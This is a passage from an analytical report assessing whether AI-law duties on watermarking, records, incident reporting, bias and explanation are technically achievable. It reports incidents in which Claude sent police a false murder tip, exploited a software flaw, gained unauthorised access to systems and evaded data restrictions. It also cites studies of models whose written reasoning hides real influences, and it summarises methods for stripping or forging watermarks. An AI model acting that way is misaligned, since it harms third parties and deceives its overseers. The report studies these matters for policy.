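The formula covers only false alarms that arise by chance. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic warns that false alarms can also arise because Claude's mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. The guidelines exempt much of that work from marking, so a detector can correctly find a mark on text that the law does not count as AI-generated.

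Because of these weaknesses, the code allows signatories to restrict text detection to verified experts until the methods improve. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some business customers among the organisations that can apply for access. An ordinary reader who doubts an article therefore generally cannot check it for Claude's marks.

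### How well marks survive

Researchers usually test a watermark against changes that ordinary users make, such as compression, and then against attacks designed to remove it. The two kinds of test give sharply different results.

Making image watermarks survive ordinary editing is close to a solved problem, but deliberate attacks can still remove them. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) identified more than 90% of generated images after cropping them to a tenth of their area, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to marked images and had a generative model restore them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks from RivaGAN, a watermark known for its resilience, while conventional distortions removed at most 3%.

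Zhao and colleagues suggested that a watermark might resist removal if it altered an image's composition instead of its fine detail. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) built an attack, *UnMarker*, that targets such marks too. It disrupts the frequency patterns that any image watermark has to use, without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It reduced detection of the most resistant mark to 43%.

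Audio watermarks are weaker even against everyday handling. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, reproduced nine published schemes and tested them against 22 types of distortion in 109 configurations. The distortions included digital processing, physical distortions and processing by AI models. None of the schemes withstood them all. The code counts playing a recording aloud and re-recording it as typical processing, so signatories' marks have to withstand some of the same kinds of change even when no one is trying to remove them.

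Text falls in between, and how reliably a mark can be detected depends on the text's length. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people and language models paraphrase watermarked passages. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is four times the length at which the code begins to require marking.

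A more determined attacker can study the watermark itself. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, sent many queries to marked models and worked out roughly which words each scheme favoured. For less than $50, they could remove marks and forge them on text the model had not written, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery can do more damage than removal because it lets someone discredit a genuine document by making it appear machine-made.

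Most of these experiments used published schemes, and a company's secret scheme may do better. Anthropic's account of its own scheme gives little reason to expect a large improvement, because the company says that heavily rewriting the text or mixing it with other writing may make the mark undetectable. According to CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, a developer has also released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

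### The impossibility result

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, supplied an impossibility result for one kind of watermark. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. They proved that strong watermarks cannot exist under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a given output is still a good response to the prompt.
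- The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality often enough, and a long series of them can lead from any good response to practically any other.

To remove the mark, an attacker takes a marked essay, replaces a short passage at random, and checks the quality. The attacker keeps the change if the essay is still good and reverts it otherwise. After enough rounds, the essay is in effect a random pick from all the good essays on that subject and no longer depends on the one the model wrote.

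A usable detector must have a low false alarm rate, so it must classify nearly all texts chosen without regard to its key as unmarked. The essay is now such a text. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. A more clever watermark does not help, because the argument relies only on the low false alarm rate.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three published text watermarks and removed all three with minor loss of quality. They used models weaker than a leading chatbot to make the changes and judge the results. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because better models are also better judges of essays.

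*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct reply, an experiment that ran the same kind of attack on a larger scale and had people assess the results. After hundreds of edits, every text still had recognisable traces of its original, so the edits had not led to a random good text. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only texts that human reviewers found acceptable.

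That is good evidence that this attack took substantial resources and was unreliable with the tools of the time, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. Better models would improve both the edits and the judging, and an attacker only needs a text that scores below the detector's threshold, not a random one. Other methods, such as learning which words a scheme favours, had already succeeded far more often.

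Other research assumes a more limited attacker. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs a text watermark that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, provably survives when a fixed share of the words is deleted or replaced at random. This is consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes an attacker who chooses which edits to keep and may continue indefinitely. A legislator could therefore require resistance to a stated amount of random damage without demanding something the proof rules out.

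Zhang and colleagues allow that weaker watermarks could stop less persistent people. Many people who share a generated image do not want to hide where it came from, and others will not bother to. So a mark can inform much of the public even if every skilled forger removes it.

### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the provider runs the model and adds the mark before the user sees the output. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained parameters, and users run the model on their own machines. The usual text watermark is a step in the software that picks each word, and users who run that software themselves can leave the step out. Early releases of the image model Stable Diffusion applied their watermark in a separate step, which users could disable by removing a line of code.

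Developers have tried to build the mark into the model's parameters. Fernandez and colleagues retrained the part of an image model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture comes out marked. But anyone who has the parameters can train them further. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods available for text against changes that users routinely make: further training, merging two models, and compressing a model to fit smaller hardware. None of the methods proved durable, even though the tests included no deliberate attempts to remove a mark.

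Signed metadata has a similar problem. A model on a user's laptop would need the private key to sign, and the user could extract that key. The code therefore relaxes the rule on safeguarding keys where local installation makes that impossible. It encourages model developers to build in watermarks, and for open-source releases it accepts a note in the documentation advising users not to remove metadata.

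A company that builds an image generator on an open model and sells it in the EU is a provider, and it can mark its output like any other provider. The gap is in marking the output of people who run the model themselves. Someone who wants an unmarked fake can download a model without a watermark instead of defeating one, so better marks on closed models will not close this gap.

### Three verdicts

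The record for December 2026, on the final text of the Act, is as follows.

| Duty | Class | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a mark | Achievable now | High | None likely |
| Attach a mark that survives ordinary editing | Achievable now for images and for long, lightly edited text; achievable with research for audio and paraphrased text | Moderate | An independent benchmark on which current commercial marks pass or fail |
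| Attach a mark that survives a determined remover | Likely infeasible | High for open-weight models, moderate for others | A watermark that survives a year of open attack by people with the best available models |

The verdict on attaching a mark is based mainly on what companies already do. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* reports that every Claude model launched since 2 August marks its text, that the mark cannot be switched off, and that roughly 190 companies have committed to the same framework. The United Nations University notes that Claude also signs image files. Claude does not generate audio or video, so it offers no precedent for them, but open standards for signed metadata already cover both. For open-weight models, the verdict applies only to a mark that is present by default.

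Interoperability falls in the same category, though the work is unfinished. Today someone checking an unfamiliar image may have to try each company's watermark detector in turn. The code's solutions include a shared detector, a common way to query all detectors, and a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector. Laboratories know how to build all of these, but there is no agreed standard yet.

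How to classify the requirement that marks survive ordinary editing depends on which edits count as ordinary. The code's list of typical processing includes cropping and compression, which good image watermarks survive, but also paraphrasing and repeated translation, which can erase the watermark from a short text. Closing the gap requires research on text watermarks that depend more on a sentence's meaning than on its exact words, and on audio watermarks that survive re-recording. Until that research succeeds, the phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" excuses watermarks that don't survive such processing.

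The same qualifier excuses a provider that used the best accepted methods, even if a skilled attacker defeats its mark. The code also makes much of this duty procedural, since signatories must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal and tampering, which they can already do. No provider could comply if an authority instead treated every successful removal as a breach.

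## Duties to keep records, disclose and report incidents

The easiest AI safety duties to meet are those to record and disclose information. A developer describes its system, keeps a log, publishes a summary or notifies an authority, usually using information it already has. Showing that the record is true and complete is a separate and often much harder task.

### Technical documentation and logs

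Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep that documentation up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the system's purpose, its main design choices, the origin of its training data, and the tests and their results. A company that makes software for sorting job applications could assemble most of this from its own files. Makers of machinery and medical devices have prepared comparable documentation for EU regulators for decades.

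The documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies with the other high-risk requirements, so this duty is only as achievable as each of those requirements. The company can show how accurate its software was on a test set, and an inspector can repeat the test. But the company cannot demonstrate an appropriate level of resistance to manipulated CVs while there is no agreed measure of resistance. The file could have an entry under every heading of the annex and still not show whether the software is resistant enough.

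NIST's framework contains a similar mixture. Under MEASURE 2.1, an organisation documents its test sets, metrics and testing tools, which takes only diligence. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the risks that remain for buyers and users, which NIST defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". An organisation can list the known risks it has left untreated, but it cannot show that the list is complete, so MANAGE 1.4 is likely infeasible if read literally.

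Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Hiring software might record the time, the model version, the CV, the score and the recruiter's decision. Banks and web services routinely keep records like these.

To make a log tamper-evident, the software adds to each entry a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes one entry breaks the link to the next. If the provider deposits the latest hash with an outsider every day, it cannot secretly rebuild the whole chain. An inspector can then confirm that the log still matches what the provider had on the day of the deposit. The hashes do not show that the entries were accurate, or that the software recorded everything it should have.

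The provider also has to decide in advance which events to record, and some problems do not show up in any single event. If hiring software scores one group of applicants slightly too low, each entry looks normal. To find the pattern, someone has to compare thousands of entries and know which applicants belong to the group.

### Training summaries, frameworks and risk reports

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks them to name large public datasets and to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, with a shorter list for small companies. Crawlers record the addresses they visit, so a developer with orderly records can compile such a list.

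Few developers volunteered this kind of information before the Commission could enforce the duty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The drop in the average overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

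The range of scores is more useful than the average for judging feasibility. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose nearly all of the listed items, so other developers' low scores are mostly a matter of choice. Developers have reasons for secrecy, since disclosing their sources helps competitors and gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

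The index measures how much companies disclose, so a company could score well with a false statement. Outsiders have few ways to check a training summary. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the passage was probably in its training data, and the summary should cover the source. A passage may have been in the data even if the model does not reproduce it, so outsiders can sometimes catch an omission but cannot confirm that the summary is complete.

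*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method called proof of learning, which might eventually fill this gap. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters during training and records which data it used at each stage. A verifier then repeats selected stages and checks that the recorded data leads from one saved version to the next. Ansari rates the method as needing research and development because nobody has yet made it both secure and efficient enough for regulators.

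Published safety frameworks are an easier case, because twelve companies had released one before any state required it. Some developers also publish their conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires such reports regularly, and the company publishes one every three to six months.

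Anthropic redacts sensitive details from these reports, such as details of its training methods, so the public cannot check the whole argument. The company aims to have independent experts review the reports. A reviewer with enough access could establish whether a report matches the company's internal evidence. Judging whether that evidence justifies the conclusion is a harder scientific question, because it depends on how well the company can test its models for danger.

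California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee may know that a report is false even when no outside test could reveal it.

### Estimating and verifying training compute

A developer whose model reaches 10^25 training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, or within two weeks of learning that the model will reach that figure. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

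operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the threshold and matches Meta's published figure.

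The total can also be estimated from the hardware used. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of use on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that maximum. Multiplying the hours by 3,600 seconds, by 10^15 and by 0.4 gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by less than a fifth, which doesn't change the model's legal status.

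The formula requires more care for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 for all of them. The smaller figure is correct, because unused parameters add no operations, and it is below the threshold. An assessor who used the total parameter count would wrongly conclude that the developer had failed to notify.

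Developers supplied all the inputs in these calculations. Ansari found that the EU's rules and the now-revoked US reporting rules both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. If a developer rents its chips, an authority could redo the hardware estimate using the cloud company's billing records. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in its own data centres, so no cloud company has such records.

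Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The following are most relevant to checking a notification.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Do not cover a developer's own data centres or combine use across providers |
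| Software that recognises training runs | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | 95% accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against disguised runs |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
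| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires research and development | Protocols are at an early stage |

Ansari based these ratings on published literature, not new experiments, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A measure rated "currently deployable" may also be only partly feasible. Inspectors can visit a data centre today, but Ansari cites earlier work that judged that the most rigorous audits, which are designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

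A developer that wants to avoid detection can split a large training run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. If the runs were spread across several cloud companies, no company would see the total. A counter on each chip would help, and the H100 already has counters for debugging, but people with access to the chip's firmware can access them. One estimate in Ansari's paper is that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain it. If manufacturers started now, the counters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

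### Reporting incidents

The main laws set the following deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
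| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days |

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days. Companies can meet these deadlines. Since 2018, EU law has required them to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report that the provider finishes later.

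All these periods begin only when the company learns of the incident. Learning of it can take far longer than reporting it, as a 2026 case involving Anthropic showed. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent a false tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

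Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. It informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says Anthropic took two months to report the incident. On these dates, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the report to police passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. The remaining nine days would meet a 15-day reporting deadline and miss a 72-hour one, but neither deadline would have made Anthropic notice the tip sooner.

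The reporting duty in SB 53 would not have applied anyway, because the law defines critical safety incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each government agency involved and withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

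Outsiders could verify the Philadelphia case because the police had their own record. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, after Anthropic contacted them, the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The public has only Anthropic's account of the cases involving organisations that remain unnamed.

Anthropic had the log of the false tip from the beginning but had not found it among a vast number of others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult such searches are. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only in August while collecting material for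 METR, an outside evaluator. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had selected for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring about the worst cases, but an automated reviewer can miss an incident, and nobody has a complete list to check its results against.

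Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Its Responsible Scaling Policy also sets a goal of logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for problems. Both measures cover the company's own use of its models. A provider of hiring software has less information about faults, because a qualified applicant whom the software wrongly rejects sees only the rejection and has no reason to report a fault.

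### Verdicts on records and reports

The verdicts for December 2026 are as follows.

| Duty | Producing the record | Showing that it is true and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Achievable now | Achievable now for accuracy figures; achievable with research for resistance to attack |
| Automatic logs | Achievable now | Achievable now for showing that nobody has altered them; achievable with research for showing that they capture the events that matter |
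| Public summary of training content | Achievable now | Achievable with research |
| Notification above 10^25 operations | Achievable now | Achievable now for declared runs on rented chips; achievable with research for undeclared runs |
| Published frameworks and risk reports | Achievable now | Achievable now for whether the developer followed its stated procedure, if a reviewer has internal access; the conclusions depend on tests of the model |
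| NIST documentation items | Achievable now for known risks | Likely infeasible for a complete list of remaining risks |
| Incident reports | Achievable now, once the developer has noticed the incident | Achievable with research for noticing incidents reliably |

Confidence is high for producing the records, because companies already produce most of them or close equivalents. Confidence is moderate for verification. The verdict on undeclared training runs would change if a chip counter were widely installed and withstood tampering by the company holding the chips. To test incident detection, an authority could have testers stage harmless incidents without warning and count how many the developer notices and reports. If a developer repeatedly caught nearly all of them, that would show that reliable detection is achievable now.

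## Duties on data, bias, explanation and human oversight

Applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects seldom find out, so the AI Act relies on the software's provider to look for such errors in advance and on the employer to watch for them in use. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants and read applications from the top of the list until it has enough people to interview. The provider must examine its data for bias, explain how to use the ranking, and design the software so that people can oversee it. The employer must give rejected applicants an explanation if they ask for one.

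The provider's duties start on 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), software already on the EU market by then has to comply only if someone later modifies it substantially, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Checking the data

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the provider to examine its data sets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. Under NIST's MEASURE 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

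Engineers have tools for this examination. Shen and colleagues list methods that find outliers, probable labelling errors and records with an unusually large influence on a model. Engineers can also measure imbalances between groups if the records include group labels. Correcting what these tools find is enough for Article 10(3), which requires data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible".

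The group labels are harder to get. Few CVs state the applicant's ethnicity, religion or health, and EU data protection law prohibits processing such information by default. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended the exception and moved it to a new article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A provider may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. It must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Employers may now do the same under the same conditions, but the exception does not require them to.

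He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, developed a way to compare groups without any single organisation holding the sensitive data. After the hiring decision, an applicant may tell an independent third party which ethnic group they belong to. The third party codes the answer as a number, say 3, and draws a large random number, say 58,214. It sends the sum, 58,217, to the employer, keeps −58,214 and deletes the original answer. Neither number alone reveals the answer. The two organisations then use multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, to calculate each group's selection rate without either learning any applicant's answer.

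InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform whose staff took part in the research, ran the method on 1.78 million applications from the first half of 2024 in about 46 minutes, so the computation works at commercial scale. It is still unknown whether applicants would volunteer sensitive data, because InfoJobs used only age and gender, which some users had already supplied, and simulated the third party internally.

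### Why common measures of fairness conflict

With group labels, the provider can calculate how the software treats each group. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. The software shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
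| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants on the shortlist) | 50% | 32% |
| Correct-selection rate (share of the shortlist that is qualified) | 80% | 50% |

The software makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so an applicant's chance of a correct decision does not depend on their group. But half of the people it recommends from group B are unqualified, compared with a fifth from group A, so a recruiter who noticed would have reason to trust its group B recommendations less. The software also fails the four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. The rule is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and group B's is 64% of group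 A's.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these measures. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants on the shortlist, *f* the share of unqualified applicants on it, and *c* the correct-selection rate:

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) / *c* × *t*

Suppose the provider wants a correct-selection rate of 80% in group B as well, while still finding 80% of the qualified applicants. The equation gives *f* = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Unqualified applicants from group A would then be four times as likely to reach the shortlist as those from group B. If the provider instead made selection rates equal, it would shortlist half of group B, or 500 people. At most 200 of them would be qualified, so the correct-selection rate could not exceed 40%.

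The same conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants in the data and 39% for white ones.

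In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the related result about scores from the earlier lending example. They also showed that their three fairness conditions can hold even approximately only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of people who qualify. The proof covers any method of scoring, so replacing the software with human recruiters would not remove the conflict.

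How much this matters in practice depends on how large a gap the law tolerates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and when they allowed a small margin, they found many models that come close to it on all three measures. In the hiring example, if the law tolerated gaps of five percentage points, the provider could lower *f* to 15% in group B, but the correct-selection rate there would rise only to 57%, still far below group A's 80%. A much more accurate product could pass. If it shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups, and 8% of the unqualified ones in group A and 3% in group B, its correct-selection rates would be 91% and 87%.

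Bell and colleagues also found that a shorter shortlist can make more models acceptable, which is encouraging for employers that interview few people. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to bring three conflicting measures closer together, with little loss of performance in the experiments.

The proofs therefore rule out a duty to equalise all the measures exactly, unless the software is perfect or the groups are equally qualified. They do not determine which measure should take priority or how large a gap is acceptable, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Equal error rates protect the individual applicant, while equal correct-selection rates let the employer trust recommendations equally across groups. Equal selection rates make most sense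 to someone who doubts that the groups really differ, for example because past recruiters decided who counted as qualified.

The AI Act leaves the choice of fairness measure open. He and colleagues note that EU discrimination law has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, and that courts judge each case on its circumstances. A court may find discrimination in software that passes a fairness test, or accept a disadvantage that the employer can justify. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that if one supplier's CV reader and another's ranking model optimise different measures, the combined product may satisfy neither. It recommends that suppliers disclose which measure they used.

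### What a bias test can miss

All the measures except the selection rate depend on knowing who is qualified. Hiring records show whom recruiters chose, not who was qualified. If past recruiters overlooked a third of the qualified people in group B, the group would have 300 qualified people instead of 200, and the software could have learned to repeat the recruiters' mistake.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) analyses a large audit study of age discrimination, a design that controls for other differences between applicants. Equalising the groups' success rates in the training data produced classifiers that looked unbiased by the usual measures, but correcting the biased labels in the test data showed that a 10% disparity remained. The paper adds that software may show no bias because it cannot assess applicants at all. A product that ranked people at random would have equal error rates in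 every group, so a fairness result means little without an accuracy result.

Small numbers also make bias hard to detect. InfoJobs had about 211 applications per vacancy on average. If 25 of them came from group B and the software shortlisted eight, the selection rate would be 32%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 50%. No one could tell from that vacancy alone whether the software treated group B worse than group A.

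Pooling vacancies gives more reliable figures, but it can hide differences that cancel out. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, using about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but the audit found substantial disparities when it broke down the totals. It covered seven stages of hiring, including recruiters' and employers' decisions, so it is also good evidence that an outsider can measure bias in a real hiring system.

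For software built on language models, the test conditions matter as much as the measure. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple prompts, telling the models not to discriminate kept the results nearly equal. With the same instruction, interview rates differed by up to 12% when the prompt also gave a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%. The gaps favoured black over white applicants and female over male applicants. Some models also inferred race from college names, so deleting applicants' names from CVs would not have solved the problem.

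Karvonen and Marks then reduced the gaps by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over texts about each group and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race or gender. While the model processed a CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%, with a small loss of general ability. A provider that can access a model only through an online interface cannot use this method, but it can still test the model under realistic conditions and choose another if the gaps are large.

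### Telling an employer how to use the ranking

"Explanation" covers several tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is telling the employer how to use the product. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that cover, among other things, the software's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The provider could write that the software ranks applicants by similarity to past hires, that it was 85% accurate in tests on office jobs, and that nobody has tested it on applicants for manual work. An employer can benefit from these instructions without knowing how the model computes a score.

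The instructions must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". Under NIST's MEASURE 2.9, organisations should explain, validate and document the model and interpret its output in context. Because the output is interpreted in context, an organisation can fit the explanation to the user, but MEASURE 2.9 includes no test of whether the explanation is accurate.

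### Giving an applicant reasons

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The role is easy to describe: the employer could say, for example, that the software ranked the applicant 140th out of 200 and that a recruiter read only the first 40 applications.

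The main elements are also easy to state if the software uses a points system. Suppose it gives 5 points for each year of experience, 10 for a second language and 20 for a professional certificate, with a cut-off of 40. An applicant with four years' experience and a second language scores 30. The employer can give a complete explanation that anyone can check by telling the applicant how they scored 30 and that the certificate would have put them above the cut-off.

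A language model has no such list of points. The provider can still test the decision by changing one detail of the CV at a time and rerunning the model. If adding the certificate moves the applicant from 140th to 35th place, the missing certificate affected the ranking. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes using counterfactuals to audit single decisions for bias, because group-level measures cannot explain one person's result.

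The EU's Court of Justice has accepted this kind of explanation in principle. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data protection case about a refused mobile phone contract, it held that handing over a complex formula does not explain an automated decision. It said that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The judgment did not concern Article 86, but it suggests that courts will not always require an account of a model's internal workings.

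Other common methods, known as feature attribution, divide the score among the details of the CV. The best known, SHAP, calculates how much each detail changes the score on average when combined with different selections of the others. These figures are easy to misread. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, using SHAP and similar methods to predict how the model would respond to a changed input can be no better than random guessing. The proof does not apply to the simpler method the paper recommends, which is to change the input and see how the model responds.

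The employer may not have the information to give even a simple explanation. Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona Activa had bought its candidate search from another company and had no access to key information about how the search matched people to jobs. A contract or a disclosure rule could fix that, so the obstacle is institutional.

It is not yet settled how demanding Article 86 will be. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have a limited effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

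### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If employers ask the language model to explain its ranking, they may pass on fluent reasons that have little to do with how it produced the ranking. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the result.

In one version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the models reasoned in writing before deciding. The gaps between groups persisted, but the models gave neutral-sounding grounds that did not reveal them. The researchers could detect the bias only by comparing results across many CVs, so an employer who read the reasoning for one rejected applicant would have found nothing wrong.

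Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The study shows that a model's written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, though the percentages may not carry over to current hiring software because both models date from early 2025 and the hints were artificial.

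Later researchers have started to test the effect of asking a model for an explanation. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of language models that screen anonymised CVs, runs every evaluation twice, once asking only for a verdict or score and once asking for two or three sentences of reasons first. The comparison is meant to show whether asking for reasons changes the size or direction of the bias.

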